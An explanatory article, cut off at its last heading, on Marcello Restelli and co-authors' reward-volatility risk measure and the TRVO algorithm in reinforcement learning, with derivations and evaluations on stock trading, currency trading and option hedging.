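# Marcello Restelli's risk-averse reinforcement learning and reward-volatility reduction

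## Measuring risk in reinforcement learning before 2019

Marcello Restelli is a full professor of computer engineering at the Politecnico di Milano, where he heads the Real-Life Reinforcement Learning Research Lab. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. SUPSI (2026), a Swiss university that hosted a talk by Restelli that May, credits him with more than 200 publications and industrial projects in finance, e-commerce, manufacturing and cars.

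In December 2019 Restelli and four co-authors, Lorenzo Bisi, Luca Sabbioni, Edoardo Vittori and Matteo Papini, proposed a new measure of risk called reward volatility, which is how much an agent's reward varies from step to step. Most earlier work had measured how much the total reward varies from one run to the next. They also built an algorithm, Trust Region Volatility Optimization (TRVO), that weighs reward volatility against expected reward. The proposal first appeared in a preprint, *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* (2019), and a revised version appeared in the AI in FinTech track of the 2020 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

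The authors worked at the Politecnico, at the ISI Foundation (a research institute in Turin) and at Banca IMI, then the investment bank of the Intesa Sanpaolo group. *Edoardo Vittori CV* lists Vittori as an analyst at the bank from 2016 to 2018, trading derivatives and pricing their credit risk, before he began a doctorate under Restelli. The tie to the bank has lasted, and in 2026 another of Restelli's doctoral students, Giovanni Dispoto, was working with a desk at Intesa Sanpaolo.

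### A trader's problem as a Markov decision process

A trader might decide each morning whether to hold a long position in a share (which gains if the price rises), a short position (which gains if it falls) or none. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of such a problem. The state is what the trader knows in the morning, such as recent prices and the position held overnight. The action is the new position, and the reward R is the day's profit or loss after trading costs. A transition rule gives the probabilities of tomorrow's state, and a starting distribution gives those of the first state. "Markov" means that tomorrow's probabilities depend only on today's state and action. This is a strong assumption for a market, but including recent prices in the state makes it somewhat more accurate.

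A policy π is the trader's rule, usually with some random choice in it, for picking an action in each state. The return G is the sum of all rewards in one run, where a discount factor γ just below 1 shrinks later rewards:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under a given policy. It obeys the Bellman equation, which splits the future into today and the rest:

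V(s) = E[ R + γV(s′) ], where s′ is tomorrow's state.

This equation is linear in V, so a computer can solve it directly when the number of states is finite and the transition rule is known. Dynamic programming then improves the policy by computing V, switching in every state to the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state, and repeating. No round makes the policy worse, and in a finite problem the procedure ends at the best one. The advantage A(s, a) is the gain in expected return from taking action a once in state s and then going back to the policy.

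The state-occupancy measure d(s) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state. With γ = 0.9, the first day has a weight of 0.1, the second 0.09, the third 0.081, and so on, with all the weights summing to 1. If the trader's policy often leads to a large short position in a rising market, that state has a large weight in d. Averaging the reward under d gives the normalised expected return J, which is the expected return times (1 − γ).

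Nobody has a transition rule for the stock market. Policy-gradient methods do without one. They write the policy as a formula with adjustable parameters θ (the weights of a neural network, for instance), let it act for many runs, and move θ along the estimated slope of the expected return:

∇E[G] = E[ G × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

*Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives the derivation. The probability of a run is a product of the policy's probabilities and the market's. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the market's terms drop out of the slope because they do not depend on θ. The resulting updates make actions in profitable runs more likely. The raw estimate is very noisy, so practitioners credit each action only with the rewards that come after it and subtract V(s), which gives an estimate of the advantage.

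### Variance of the return

All of this maximises an average. On average, a policy that earns €10,000 every month is no better than one that gains €1 million or loses €980,000 on the toss of a coin. Finance has had a standard remedy since Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on portfolios, which is to penalise variance. In reinforcement learning the return variance is the variance of G across runs,

σ² = E[ (G − J/(1−γ))² ],

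and the mean-variance objective is J/(1−γ) − λσ², where λ ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty. One can also cap the variance and maximise the return, or do the reverse.

Computing σ² for a fixed policy is not much harder than computing V. In 1982 Matthew Sobel gave a recursion for it. Write U(s) for the expected squared return from s. Since the return from today is r + γG′, where r is today's reward (fixed by state and action) and G′ the return from tomorrow, squaring gives

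U(s) = r² + 2γr E[V(s′)] + γ² E[U(s′)],

and the variance is U(s) − V(s)². Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2017), in *Risk-averse Decision-making & Control*, point out that the equations for U and V are jointly linear.

Variance makes policy improvement difficult because it lacks the monotonicity that dynamic programming relies on. If one policy has a higher value than another in every state tomorrow, then today's action followed by that policy also has the higher value. But a policy can have lower variance in every state tomorrow and still have higher variance seen from today. Suppose there is no discounting and the market is equally likely to open up or down tomorrow. Under one policy, a trader then gets 0 or 2 with equal probability in either case, so the variance is 1 in both of tomorrow's states and also 1 seen from today. Under a second policy, the trader gets exactly 3 if the market opens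 up and exactly −1 if it opens down. The mean seen from today is still 1, and the variance is zero in both of tomorrow's states, but the variance seen from today rises to 4 because the two possible outcomes are further apart.

Bisi's thesis, *Algorithms for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which Restelli supervised, cites a 2011 proof by Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis that the constrained mean-variance problem is NP-hard, so an efficient general method for it is unlikely to exist. Bisi also gives a small example in which the frontier of best trade-offs bends inwards, so some trade-offs that a trader might want can't be reached with any choice of λ.

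These results rule out an efficient general route to the best policy, but they leave room for local improvement. Dotan Di Castro, Aviv Tamar and Mannor took that course in 2012 with a policy gradient for the variance:

∇σ² = E[ G² × Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] − 2 E[G] ∇E[G]

The second term multiplies two expectations, and a single run cannot give an unbiased estimate of such a product. Their algorithm therefore keeps estimates of the mean and variance, updates them after every run, and uses them to update θ at a slower rate. It penalises variance only above a chosen limit. The method converges to a local optimum, which may be far from the best policy, and squaring G amplifies the noise. Luo and colleagues compared nine measures of spread and found that the variance-based ones made policy updates unstable.

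### The worst cases

Variance counts unexpectedly large gains as risk, as well as losses. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) covers only the worst outcomes, averaging them over a given percentage of cases. If a trading policy has 20 equally likely outcomes, and the two worst are losses of €50,000 and €30,000, its CVaR at 10% is the average of those two, −€40,000. Value at risk (VaR), an older measure from banking, is the threshold for the worst 10%, −€30,000. If the worst loss were €500,000, VaR would still be −€30,000, but CVaR would drop to −€265,000.

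CVaR is also a coherent risk measure, which means it satisfies four axioms: monotonicity, convexity, translation invariance and positive homogeneity. Monotonicity requires that an outcome that is always better never counts as riskier. The mean-variance objective violates this axiom. For example, a profit spread evenly between 2 and 12 is always better than one spread evenly between 0 and 1, but with λ = 1 the better profit scores about −1.33 and the worse one about 0.42.

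Tamar, Yonatan Glassner and Mannor derived a policy gradient for CVaR in 2015. The learner runs the policy many times, sorts the returns, and computes the slope from the worst ones alone, weighting each by its distance below the VaR threshold. At a 5% level, 950 of every 1,000 runs contribute only to locating the threshold, so the method needs a great deal of data. In the same year Tamar, Yinlam Chow, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Mannor extended the approach to coherent risk measures in general. Chow, Ghavamzadeh, Lucas Janson and Marco Pavone (2017) used CVaR as a limit instead: maximise expected return, subject to a CVaR no worse than a set level. They relied on a formula that removes the sorting,

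CVaR = max over ρ of { ρ − E[max(ρ − G, 0)]/α },

where α is the percentage and the best ρ is the VaR. Their algorithm adjusts ρ fastest, the policy more slowly, and the price of breaking the limit slowest of all.

### When the losses fall

If one trader makes €1,000 a day for ten days and another alternates between making €51,000 and losing €49,000, both always finish €10,000 up. Without discounting, both have zero return variance and the same CVaR, because every measure of the total return ignores when the profits and losses occur. A bank cannot ignore the timing because it monitors its positions daily, and the second trader could breach a loss limit on day two. The 2019 preprint starts from this objection, and the 2020 version repeats it against the whole earlier literature, which it describes as concerned only with long-term risk.

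For mean-variance and CVaR methods the charge is fair. It is too sweeping for John Moody and Matthew Saffell, whose 2001 trading method the 2020 version includes in it. They used the Sharpe ratio, average profit divided by its standard deviation, and they computed it from the results of single trading periods. Their trader is a small function that takes recent price changes and its own last position and outputs the next position. After each period it receives as reward the amount by which the latest result R moves a running Sharpe ratio. With A and B as running averages of R and R², that amount is

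[ B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B) ] / (B − A²)^(3/2).

For a profitable trader, this peaks at R = B/A. Beyond that point, larger gains lower the reward because they make the record more erratic. The objective therefore already accounted for step-by-step variation, but a ratio fixes a single trade-off, so the method had no setting for how much risk to accept. Jerzy Filar, Lodewijk Kallenberg and Huey-Miin Lee had also penalised per-step variance in 1989, for problems that maximise the long-run average reward without discounting.

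Looking only at single steps also has a drawback, because it can miss the risk of losses adding up. Bisi reproduces an example by Takayuki Osogami in which a person either pays $1,000 today or takes a 4.75% chance of paying $1,000 on each of 20 days. The gamble costs $950 on average but can cost $20,000, so a cautious person might well prefer the sure payment. No utility function applied to each day's payment separately can express that preference, because on any one day the payment is either $1,000 or nothing.

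### Risk from the learning itself

Even a perfectly understood policy has uncertain returns in a random market. The 2020 version calls this inherent risk, and the measures above all address it. Model risk arises because the learner has imperfect information about the environment, so an update meant to improve the policy may make it worse. When a system learns while trading real money, one bad update can be expensive, whatever the system's objective.

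Work on safe updates goes back to a 2002 result by Sham Kakade and John Langford. For an old policy π and a new one π̃,

J(π̃) − J(π) = Σₛ d_π̃(s) Σₐ π̃(a|s) A_π(s, a).

In the trader's case, the gain from a new policy is the average advantage of its actions, measured against the old policy, over the states the new policy will visit. Those states are unknown because the new policy hasn't been tried, but if the two policies are close, the states visited under the old one are a reasonable approximation. Kakade and Langford therefore mixed a little of the new policy into the old, in a proportion small enough that the guaranteed gain outweighs the possible error.

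Restelli joined this line of work well before he published on reward volatility. In *Safe Policy Iteration* (2013), Matteo Pirotta, Restelli, Alessio Pecorino and Daniele Calandriello tightened the bound and let the mixing proportion differ from state to state, which permits larger steps. That same year, Pirotta, Restelli and Luca Bascetta applied similar reasoning to the step size of policy gradients. Bisi concedes that algorithms that follow the bounds rigorously tend to learn too slowly for large problems.

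Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, trades some theoretical rigour for faster learning. Its theory guarantees that the new policy's expected return is at least an estimate made with the old policy's states, minus a penalty for the distance between the two policies. The penalty grows with 1/(1−γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so applying it exactly would allow only tiny steps. The practical algorithm instead maximises the estimate under a fixed, tunable limit on the distance. TRPO does not account for inherent risk, since it maximises expected return alone. Extending its argument to a risk-averse objective requires a risk measure with a linear Bellman equation, which the return variance lacks.

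## Reward volatility and the TRVO algorithm, 2019–2020

*Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* defines reward volatility as the variance of the single-step reward under the state-occupancy measure:

ν² = E[ (R − J)² ], where the states follow d and the actions follow π.

An equivalent form goes through a run day by day and discounts each squared deviation:

ν² = (1−γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ (Rₜ − J)² ]

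Take again the steady and the erratic trader who both finish €10,000 up after ten days, and weight all days equally. The steady trader has a ν² of zero. The erratic one is €50,000 away from the daily average of €1,000 every day, so ν² is 2.5 billion squared euros. The mean-volatility objective subtracts a multiple of this from the average reward:

η = J − λν²

With λ = 10⁻⁷, the steady trader scores 1,000 and the erratic one 750. λ depends on the currency unit, so if the bank kept its books in thousands of euros, λ would have to be 1,000 times as large to express the same preference.

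In the paper, the reward is a function of state and action alone. A day's trading profit also depends on the next price, but the results still hold if the averages are also taken over that price.

### A bound on the return variance

The authors prove that reward volatility limits the return variance:

σ² ≤ ν² / (1−γ)²

Expanding the squares gives σ² = E[G²] − J²/(1−γ)² and ν² = E[R²] − J², where the average of R² is under d. After multiplying the first equation by (1−γ)², the J² terms match, so it is enough to show that (1−γ)² E[G²] ≤ E[R²]. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares. Splitting each term γᵗRₜ of the return into γ^(t/2) and γ^(t/2)Rₜ gives

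G² ≤ (Σₜ γᵗ)(Σₜ γᵗRₜ²) = Σₜ γᵗRₜ² / (1−γ).

Taking expectations and multiplying by (1−γ)² leaves (1−γ) E[Σₜ γᵗRₜ²] on the right, which is the average of R² under d.

The bound can be exact. If a coin toss on the first day fixes the reward at +1 or −1 for ever, ν² is 1 and, at γ = 0.99, σ² is 10,000, which equals the bound. If a new toss decides the reward each day, ν² and the bound stay the same, but gains and losses largely cancel, and σ² is only 1/(1−γ²), or about 50. For independent rewards with a constant mean and variance, the bound exceeds the true variance by a factor of (1+γ)/(1−γ), which is 199 at γ = 0.99. Driving ν² towards zero therefore forces σ² down, but a trader can infer very little about the size of σ² from a moderate ν².

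The two coin examples differ only in how rewards on different days are related, which ν² ignores. *Markov Chain Variance Estimation* (Agrawal, Prashanth and Maguluri, 2024) gives the exact effect of these relationships for problems without discounting. Over a long run, the variance of the total reward, divided by the number of steps, equals the per-step variance plus twice the sum of the covariances between rewards one step apart, two steps apart and so on. The per-step variance alone therefore understates long-run risk when losses tend to follow losses and overstates it when gains tend to follow losses.

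This is also why low return variance doesn't imply low reward volatility, as the two traders show. Bisi gives another example, a policy of holding a share whose price swings widely but ends where it started.

### Two paths with the same return

The 2019 preprint makes the same point with a small deterministic problem. An agent repeats a two-step round trip forever, using either of two paths. On the smooth path it loses 1 on the way out and gains 1/γ (1.11 when γ = 0.9) on the way back. On the rough path it loses 10 and gains 10/γ (11.11). It loses 90 if it changes paths halfway, so no good policy does this. Discounting by one step makes each gain exactly cancel the loss before it, so J = 0 on both paths.

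The outward steps have a total weight of 1/(1+γ) in the state-occupancy measure, and the return steps γ/(1+γ). For a loss of size x, therefore,

ν² = [ x² + γ(x/γ)² ] / (1+γ) = x²/γ.

That comes to 1.11 on the smooth path and 111 on the rough one. Nothing in the problem is random, so the return is zero every time on both paths. The variance and CVaR of the return are therefore zero on both, and neither measure distinguishes them.

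The paper next makes the rough path slightly more profitable by raising its gain to (10 + ε)/γ and the smooth path's gain to (1 + ε/2)/γ, with ε between 0 and 1. J becomes ε/(1+γ) on the rough path and half of that on the smooth one. Both return variances are still zero, so the rough path scores higher on the mean-variance objective however small ε is. It also scores higher on CVaR, which equals the return when nothing is random.

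Under the mean-volatility objective, which path scores higher depends on λ. The volatility is now (x + J)²/γ. With ε = 0.5, the rough path has J = 0.263 and volatility ν² = 117, and the smooth path has J = 0.132 and ν² = 1.42. The rough path earns 0.132 more per step but has about 115.6 more volatility, so the smooth path scores higher once λ exceeds roughly 0.0011. A λ above 0.0022 is enough for any ε in the paper's range.

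Like any variance, though, ν² treats gains and losses alike. Two bets illustrate this when γ = 0, so that only the first reward counts. The first has a 1% chance of losing 9.9 and otherwise gains 0.1. The second has a 1% chance of gaining 9.9 and otherwise loses 0.1. Both have a mean of zero and a variance of 0.99, so they have the same η for every λ, but their CVaRs at 1% are −9.9 and −0.1, respectively. The first bet resembles selling insurance against a market crash and the second resembles buying it, and a bank's risk managers would want a measure that distinguishes them.

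### A Bellman equation for volatility

To optimise η, the authors define an action-volatility function X(s, a). It is the expected discounted sum of squared deviations from J when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. It obeys

X(s, a) = (R(s, a) − J)² + γE[ X(s′, a′) ],

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. For a given policy J is just a number, so this equation is linear in X. It has the same form as the equation for the action value Q(s, a), the expected return after taking a in s, with the squared deviation in place of the reward. Sobel's recursion for the squared return has an additional term that multiplies today's reward by tomorrow's value.

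Because both equations are linear, they combine into one. The function Q^λ = Q − λX is the action value of a problem whose reward is R − λ(R − J)².

This reward is difficult to optimize because it depends on the policy. Changing the agent's action in one state changes J, which changes the reward in every other state. Standard value-based methods such as dynamic programming assume a fixed reward, so the 2020 version rules them out. Policy gradient methods can also fail. If the reward were R − J, for example, every policy would have an average reward of zero, so the true gradient would be zero everywhere. But the usual formula treats J as a constant and would give the gradient of J.

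With the squared deviation, this error disappears. The part of the slope that comes from J's dependence on the policy is −2(R − J)∇J. Its average under the state-occupancy measure is −2∇J × E[R − J], and E[R − J] is zero because J is the average of R. Put another way, the mean is the centre that makes the average squared deviation smallest, so a tiny shift in the centre makes no first-order difference. This leaves the authors' policy gradient theorem:

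∇ν² = E[ ∇log π(a|s) X(s, a) ]
∇η = E[ ∇log π(a|s) Q^λ(s, a) ]

### Estimating the slope

The first algorithm built on this theorem is VOLA-PG (Volatility-Averse Policy Gradient). Each iteration runs the current policy N times and estimates the average reward, Ĵ. It then replaces each reward R with R − λ(R − Ĵ)² and updates the policy's parameters along the estimated gradient.

Squaring an estimate introduces a bias, because the average of Ĵ² exceeds J² by the variance of Ĵ. The authors' remedy is triple sampling. They compute one estimate, Ĵ₁, from a first set of runs and another, Ĵ₂, from a second set, and take the rewards from a third. They then replace the square with the product

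(R − Ĵ₁)(R − Ĵ₂).

Since the three sets are independent, the two errors average out separately and the expected product is (R − J)². With a single set, the estimate of ν² is too low by the variance of Ĵ, for the same reason that statisticians divide by n − 1 in a sample variance. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The preprint's version of VOLA-PG uses a single set, while the version in Bisi's thesis collects 3N runs and splits them into three.

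In both texts, the gradient estimate has a factor of (1−γ)/(1−γᵀ) on the penalty, where T is the length of a run, but the theorem has no such factor. With γ = 0.99 and runs of 50 steps, the factor is about 0.025, so the printed formula penalises volatility about 40 times less than η does at the same λ.

### From a slope to a guaranteed improvement

The gradient gives a direction for changing the policy, but not how far the policy can safely move in that direction. When a larger step takes policy π to a new policy π̃, the change in average reward from J to J̃ does matter.

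Suppose the agent follows the new policy but still measures deviations from the old J. The average squared deviation around the wrong centre is the variance plus the square of the shift, ν̃² + (J̃ − J)². The new policy's average of the old reward R − λ(R − J)² is therefore

J̃ − λν̃² − λ(J̃ − J)² = η̃ − λ(J̃ − J)².

With J held at its old value this reward is fixed, so Kakade and Langford's result applies to it. Their result equates the same average with η plus the expected advantage of the new policy's actions. Setting the two expressions equal gives

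η̃ − η = Σₛ d_π̃(s) Σₐ π̃(a|s) A^λ(s, a) + λ(J̃ − J)².

The mean-volatility advantage A^λ(s, a) is Q^λ(s, a) minus the average of Q^λ over the old policy's actions in state s. The last term is a bonus that is never negative, whether the expected return has risen or fallen.

The 2019 preprint gives the bonus differently, as λ(1−γ)² times the square of the expected ordinary advantage. The paper normalises the weights in d to sum to 1, so the expected advantage already equals J̃ − J and the factor (1−γ)² is a mistake. At γ = 0.99 it makes the bonus 10,000 times too small. The proof in the appendix correctly puts the factor in front of a discounted sum over time, but the authors did not remove it when they rewrote that sum as an average under d. Bisi prints λ(J̃ − J)², without the factor. The mistake doesn't affect the algorithm, which drops the bonus.

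As in TRPO, the authors then substitute the old policy's states for those that the new policy will visit, which gives the estimate

L(π̃) = η + Σₛ d_π(s) Σₐ π̃(a|s) A^λ(s, a),

and they subtract a penalty for the possible error:

η̃ ≥ L(π̃) − [2εγ/(1−γ)] × D(π, π̃)

D is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, taken in the state where the policies differ most. In the algorithm, ε is the largest absolute value of A^λ over all states and actions. The preprint's theorem instead uses the largest average advantage under the new policy, which is too small because, for nearly identical policies, the penalty would shrink faster than the error it has to cover.

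If the new policy is the same as the old one, the right-hand side equals η. Its maximum is therefore at least η, and a policy that attains the maximum can't be worse than the old one. TRVO repeats this step:

1. Run the current policy N times.
2. Estimate J from the rewards.
3. Estimate the mean-volatility advantages A^λ.
4. Choose the parameters that maximise L minus the penalty, and make the result the current policy.

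With λ = 0, this is TRPO. As in TRPO, the practical version replaces the penalty, which at γ = 0.99 is 198ε times the divergence, with a fixed limit on the average divergence, and uses estimated advantages. The preprint acknowledges that TRPO loses its formal guarantee under these approximations. TRVO loses its guarantee too, so an update can make η worse, although the preprint's conclusion still describes an update that "ensures a monotonic improvement".

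The preprint's appendix describes a more rigorous alternative, a version of VOLA-PG that computes its own step size and number of runs. It guarantees with high probability that no update lowers η, but only for policies that change smoothly with their parameters. The step size is 1/(2L), where L is now a bound on the curvature of η. One term of L grows with 1/(1−γ)³, which is a million at γ = 0.99. The authors call this version less practical than TRVO.

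### Earlier work on per-step variance

The preprint says that it analyses the variance of the reward at each time step "for the first time", and the 2020 version adds "to the best of our knowledge". As a claim about per-step variance in general, this is wrong. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Filar, Kallenberg and Lee proposed both the long-run variance of the total reward and the per-period stationary variance for average-reward problems in 1989. The stationary variance is the variance of a single reward once the process has settled into its long-run pattern. It differs from ν² only in weighting states by their long-run frequencies instead of their discounted ones. If every policy in a problem settles into such a pattern, ν² approaches the stationary variance as γ approaches 1.

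Discounting alone may not distinguish the two works either, because Filar et al.'s *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes* also covers discounted problems, with a penalty for variability in the stream of rewards. It optimises over discounted state-action frequencies, which are the state-occupancy measure with actions included, to find the best policies.

Others developed the idea of reducing reward volatility before 2019. *Mean-variance tradeoffs in an undiscounted MDP* (1994) showed how to compute the Pareto frontier between the mean and variance of the stationary reward when the transition rules are known. When the rules are unknown, the agent has to learn. Gosavi (2009) credits Makoto Sato and Shigenobu Kobayashi with a 2001 policy-gradient approach to the variance-penalised problem.

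The closest precedent is a paper that the preprint itself cites. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Variance-Constrained Actor-Critic Algorithms for Discounted and Average Reward MDPs*, define the long-run variance of a policy as the limit of

(1/T) E[ Σₜ (Rₜ − ρ)² ],

where ρ is the long-run average reward. They derive its gradient and use it to control simulated traffic lights. They also found that it was much easier to work with than the variance of a discounted return, whose gradient requires the slope of the value function in every state. For discounted problems they nevertheless kept the return variance, and estimated its slope by perturbing the policy's parameters at random and comparing the results. Bisi and his co-authors instead carried the per-step variance over to the discounted setting, where it allowed them to use TRPO's machinery.

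The preprint's narrower claim, that TRVO is the first risk-averse trust-region algorithm, is better supported. Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh prove that their methods converge to a locally optimal policy, but this does not guarantee that any given update improves the policy. The preprint's bound on the return variance and its improvement bound for η are also more distinctive than the measure itself.

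## Tests on trading and hedging, 2019–2023

Because ν² is only a loose upper bound on the return variance, a policy with low volatility could still have quite unpredictable returns. *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction* first tests how much this matters on a simulated portfolio problem from Di Castro, Tamar and Mannor. An investor divides money between a liquid asset with a fixed interest rate and an illiquid one whose rate switches between a low and a high value. The illiquid asset ties up the money until it matures, and it may default.

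Restelli and his colleagues trained VOLA-PG, the simpler of their two algorithms, and a mean-variance policy gradient, each with a range of values for λ. When they plotted return variance against expected return, the two Pareto frontiers almost coincided. On this problem, penalising volatility reduced return variance about as well as penalising return variance directly. This doesn't hold for every problem, since the two penalties can favour different paths in the two-path problem.

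### Trading the S&P 500

The next test used real daily values of the S&P 500 share index from the 1980s to 2019, in 50-day episodes. Each day the agent took a position of −1 (short), 0 or 1 (long). It paid a fee of 7·10⁻⁵ per unit of change in position, so switching from long to short cost 0.014% of the sum traded.

The 2020 version compares TRVO with three baselines. MV-PG is the mean-variance policy gradient, and direct reinforcement learning is Moody and Saffell's trading method. The third, TRPO-exp, is ordinary TRPO with each reward R replaced by

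(1 − e^(−cR)) / c,

where c sets the risk aversion. For small rewards this is roughly R − cR²/2, which penalises the squared reward instead of the squared deviation from J. For larger rewards it also treats losses as worse than equal gains: with c = 1, a gain of 1 counts as 0.63 and a loss of 1 as −1.72.

Restelli and his colleagues drew two frontiers for each method, plotting expected return against reward volatility in one and against return variance in the other. On the volatility frontier, TRVO dominated TRPO-exp. This comparison is the most informative because the two methods share an optimiser and differ only in how they treat risk. MV-PG takes plain gradient steps, so any gap between it and TRVO could come from the optimiser rather than the risk measure. In the 2019 preprint, VOLA-PG fell well behind TRVO after the same number of iterations despite having the same objective, so the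 optimiser clearly matters. No CVaR method was included, so the test gives no indication of how TRVO would fare against one in the worst cases.

All the S&P results are also in-sample, meaning that the authors tested the policies on the same prices they used to train them. The chart in the authors' slides shows expected returns of up to about 0.15. If that is the profit over an episode as a share of the sum traded, it means a 15% return in ten weeks, far more than anyone should expect on new prices. The frontiers are useful for comparing the algorithms as optimisers but are weak evidence about future profits.

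### Currencies, on unseen data

The 2020 version also includes a test on data the agents had not seen. They trained on one-minute prices of the dollar against the euro and the yen from 2017, with 1,170 steps a day, and were tested on prices from 2018. The least risk-averse policies lay at the high-return end of the frontier on the training data, but on the test data other policies returned at least as much with less volatility. Returns also shrank for all the policies. The slides' training chart extends to an expected return of about 0.03, but the test chart extends only to about 0.006 and shows some policies losing money.

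Overfitting is a natural explanation. Price changes from one minute to the next are mostly noise, and a policy trained only to maximize return will learn patterns that appeared in 2017 by chance. A volatility penalty makes the agent stay out of the market more often, so it acts on fewer of these patterns.

But the market may also have changed, so that a pattern that was real in 2017 was gone by 2018. A single test year can't separate the two explanations. Holding back some days of 2017 for testing would have helped. The result also doesn't show that the remedy has to target reward volatility, since anything that discourages trading, such as a higher fee during training, might have worked as well.

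### Learning from a fixed set of prices

Later that year, Restelli and several of the same co-authors took a different approach to currencies in *Foreign Exchange Trading* (Bisi, Liotet et al., 2020). They used fitted Q-iteration, which learns from a fixed dataset instead of from fresh runs of the current policy. It first predicts the immediate reward of each action from the state. Each later round adds the best predicted value of the next state to that reward and fits the prediction again, which extends the planning horizon by one step, here a minute. Errors also build up over the rounds, so their number has to be limited.

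The agent sees the last 60 one-minute prices of the euro in dollars, the time of day and its own position, and chooses to be long, short or out of the market. Each position is worth $100,000, and each unit of change in position costs $2. The test assumes that the agent's trades don't move the price, so the earnings from each of the three actions can be calculated for each of the three starting positions. Each recorded price therefore gives nine training examples.

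Fitted Q-iteration is a value-based method and needs a fixed reward, so the researchers replaced the volatility penalty with the same exponential transformation as in TRPO-exp. They also made λ an input, so that one training run covers many degrees of risk aversion. They trained with four values of λ between 10 and 500 and then obtained policies for 50 values in that range.

For the out-of-sample test, they trained on two consecutive years, chose the settings on the year before and tested on the year after. The average profits on the $100,000 position were $11,218 in 2017, $646 in 2018 and $5,219 in 2019. The standard deviations between training runs were $1,785, $2,497 and $1,275, so the 2018 profit is indistinguishable from zero. These deviations reflect only the randomness of the learning and leave out the luck of a particular market year. They also assume that every order is filled immediately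 at the current price, which they call unrealistic.

Risk-neutral agents earned all of those profits. For the risk-averse agents, Bisi and colleagues give a frontier on the training data, along with charts of two agents trading in 2018. The more cautious of the two mostly stayed out of the market. The experiment is decent evidence that the batch method can find tradable patterns in some years, but it hardly tests whether risk aversion helps on new data.

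### What hedging an option involves

It is hard to test a risk measure on speculative trading, because the results depend heavily on whether the market is predictable. Hedging is a better test, since its main purpose is to keep daily profits and losses small.

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike, on a future date. Suppose a share costs €100 and a bank holds a 60-day call with a strike of €100. The option will be worth €10 if the share ends at €110, and nothing if it ends below €100. With an annual volatility of 20%, the standard Black-Scholes formula gives a value today of about €3.24.

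The bank wants to avoid betting on the share. The option's delta is how much its value changes when the share price rises by €1, and here it is about 0.5. In a delta hedge, the bank therefore sells half a share short, so that if the price rises slightly, it gains about as much on the option as it loses on the short position. But delta changes with the price. At €102 it is about 0.6, so the bank must sell another tenth of a share, and if the price falls back, it must buy that tenth back.

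In the Black-Scholes model, trading is continuous and free, and the delta hedge removes all the risk. A real trader pays for every adjustment to the hedge and makes them only at intervals, which leaves some risk. Trading less saves money but leaves the bank more exposed to the share price, and λ can control this trade-off.

### TRVO against the delta hedge

Vittori, Trapletti and Restelli (2020), in *Option Hedging with Risk Averse Reinforcement Learning*, trained TRVO on this problem in a simulated market with five prices a day. The state consists of the share price, the option's value, its delta and the current hedge. The action is the new hedge, between 0 and 1 share. The reward is the change in the option's value, minus the change in the value of the shares sold short, minus the transaction cost, which for a trade of n shares is

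0.05 × (|n| + 0.01n²).

Trading half a share thus costs about €0.025. The objective in the paper has a plus sign before λν², which would reward volatility, but the slides by Vittori and colleagues have the correct minus sign.

With no transaction costs, the agent learned to copy the delta hedge, which is close to optimal in that case. When costs were added, the delta hedge spent an average of €0.286 per option, or 9% of the option's initial value. Agents trained with different values of λ all spent less. They leave a gap between their hedge and the delta, in case the delta moves back, and trade only when the gap grows too large. The allowed gap is wide for small λ and nearly vanishes at λ = 20, where the agent again follows the delta hedge.

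The authors tested the agents on 2,000 new scenarios and then, without retraining, under other conditions. Each cell in the table gives the gain in average profit over the delta hedge, followed by the change in the standard deviation of the total profit. The delta hedge's standard deviation in the standard test was about 0.18.

| λ | Same conditions as in training | Share volatility of 30% instead of 20% | Portfolio of options with strikes from 90 to 110 |
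|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.20 / +0.17 | +0.20 / +0.37 | +0.15 / +0.22 |
| 1 | +0.17 / +0.08 | +0.17 / +0.17 | +0.13 / +0.10 |
| 2 | +0.14 / +0.03 | +0.13 / +0.08 | +0.10 / +0.05 |
| 5 | +0.08 / −0.01 | +0.07 / +0.02 | +0.06 / +0.02 |
| 10 | +0.05 / −0.01 | +0.04 / +0.01 | +0.03 / +0.02 |

The paper describes the frontier as strictly dominating the delta hedge in both profit and risk. In the training conditions, this holds for agents with λ of 5 or more, though their risk is only slightly lower. For single options with a strike of 95 or 105 instead of 100, it holds for agents with λ of 4 or more. In the more volatile market and for the portfolio, every agent earned more than the delta hedge, but none had a lower standard deviation.

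For λ = 2, the paper reports that the agent beat the delta hedge in 81% of scenarios, with an average gain of 0.15 and an average shortfall of 0.014. This makes the gains look more than ten times as large as the shortfalls. However, the paper also reports that the worst 5% of scenarios fell short by at least 0.09, which alone would put the average shortfall among the losing 19% above 0.02. The reported averages make sense if they were taken over all 2,000 scenarios, because 0.15 − 0.014 is close to the overall gain of 0.14. On that reading, the agent gained about 0.19 on average when it beat the delta hedge and fell short by about 0.07 when it didn't, which is still favourable but much less lopsided.

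Quadrupling trading costs raised the agents' largest savings about fourfold, from 0.2 to 0.8. Because these costs vary from one scenario to another, an agent that trades less at the higher level can also have a more predictable total profit.

The delta hedge is a weak baseline, though. Restelli and his coauthors expect market makers to use more sophisticated tools, and mathematicians have been developing hedging rules for markets with transaction costs since the 1980s. Some of those rules also leave the hedge unchanged until it drifts too far from its target. Comparing TRVO with them would have shown whether it improved on them or rediscovered a known method. The agents also had trouble with portfolios whose options expire on different dates, and Restelli and his coauthors suggest using a separate agent for each date.

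### Credit options and real prices

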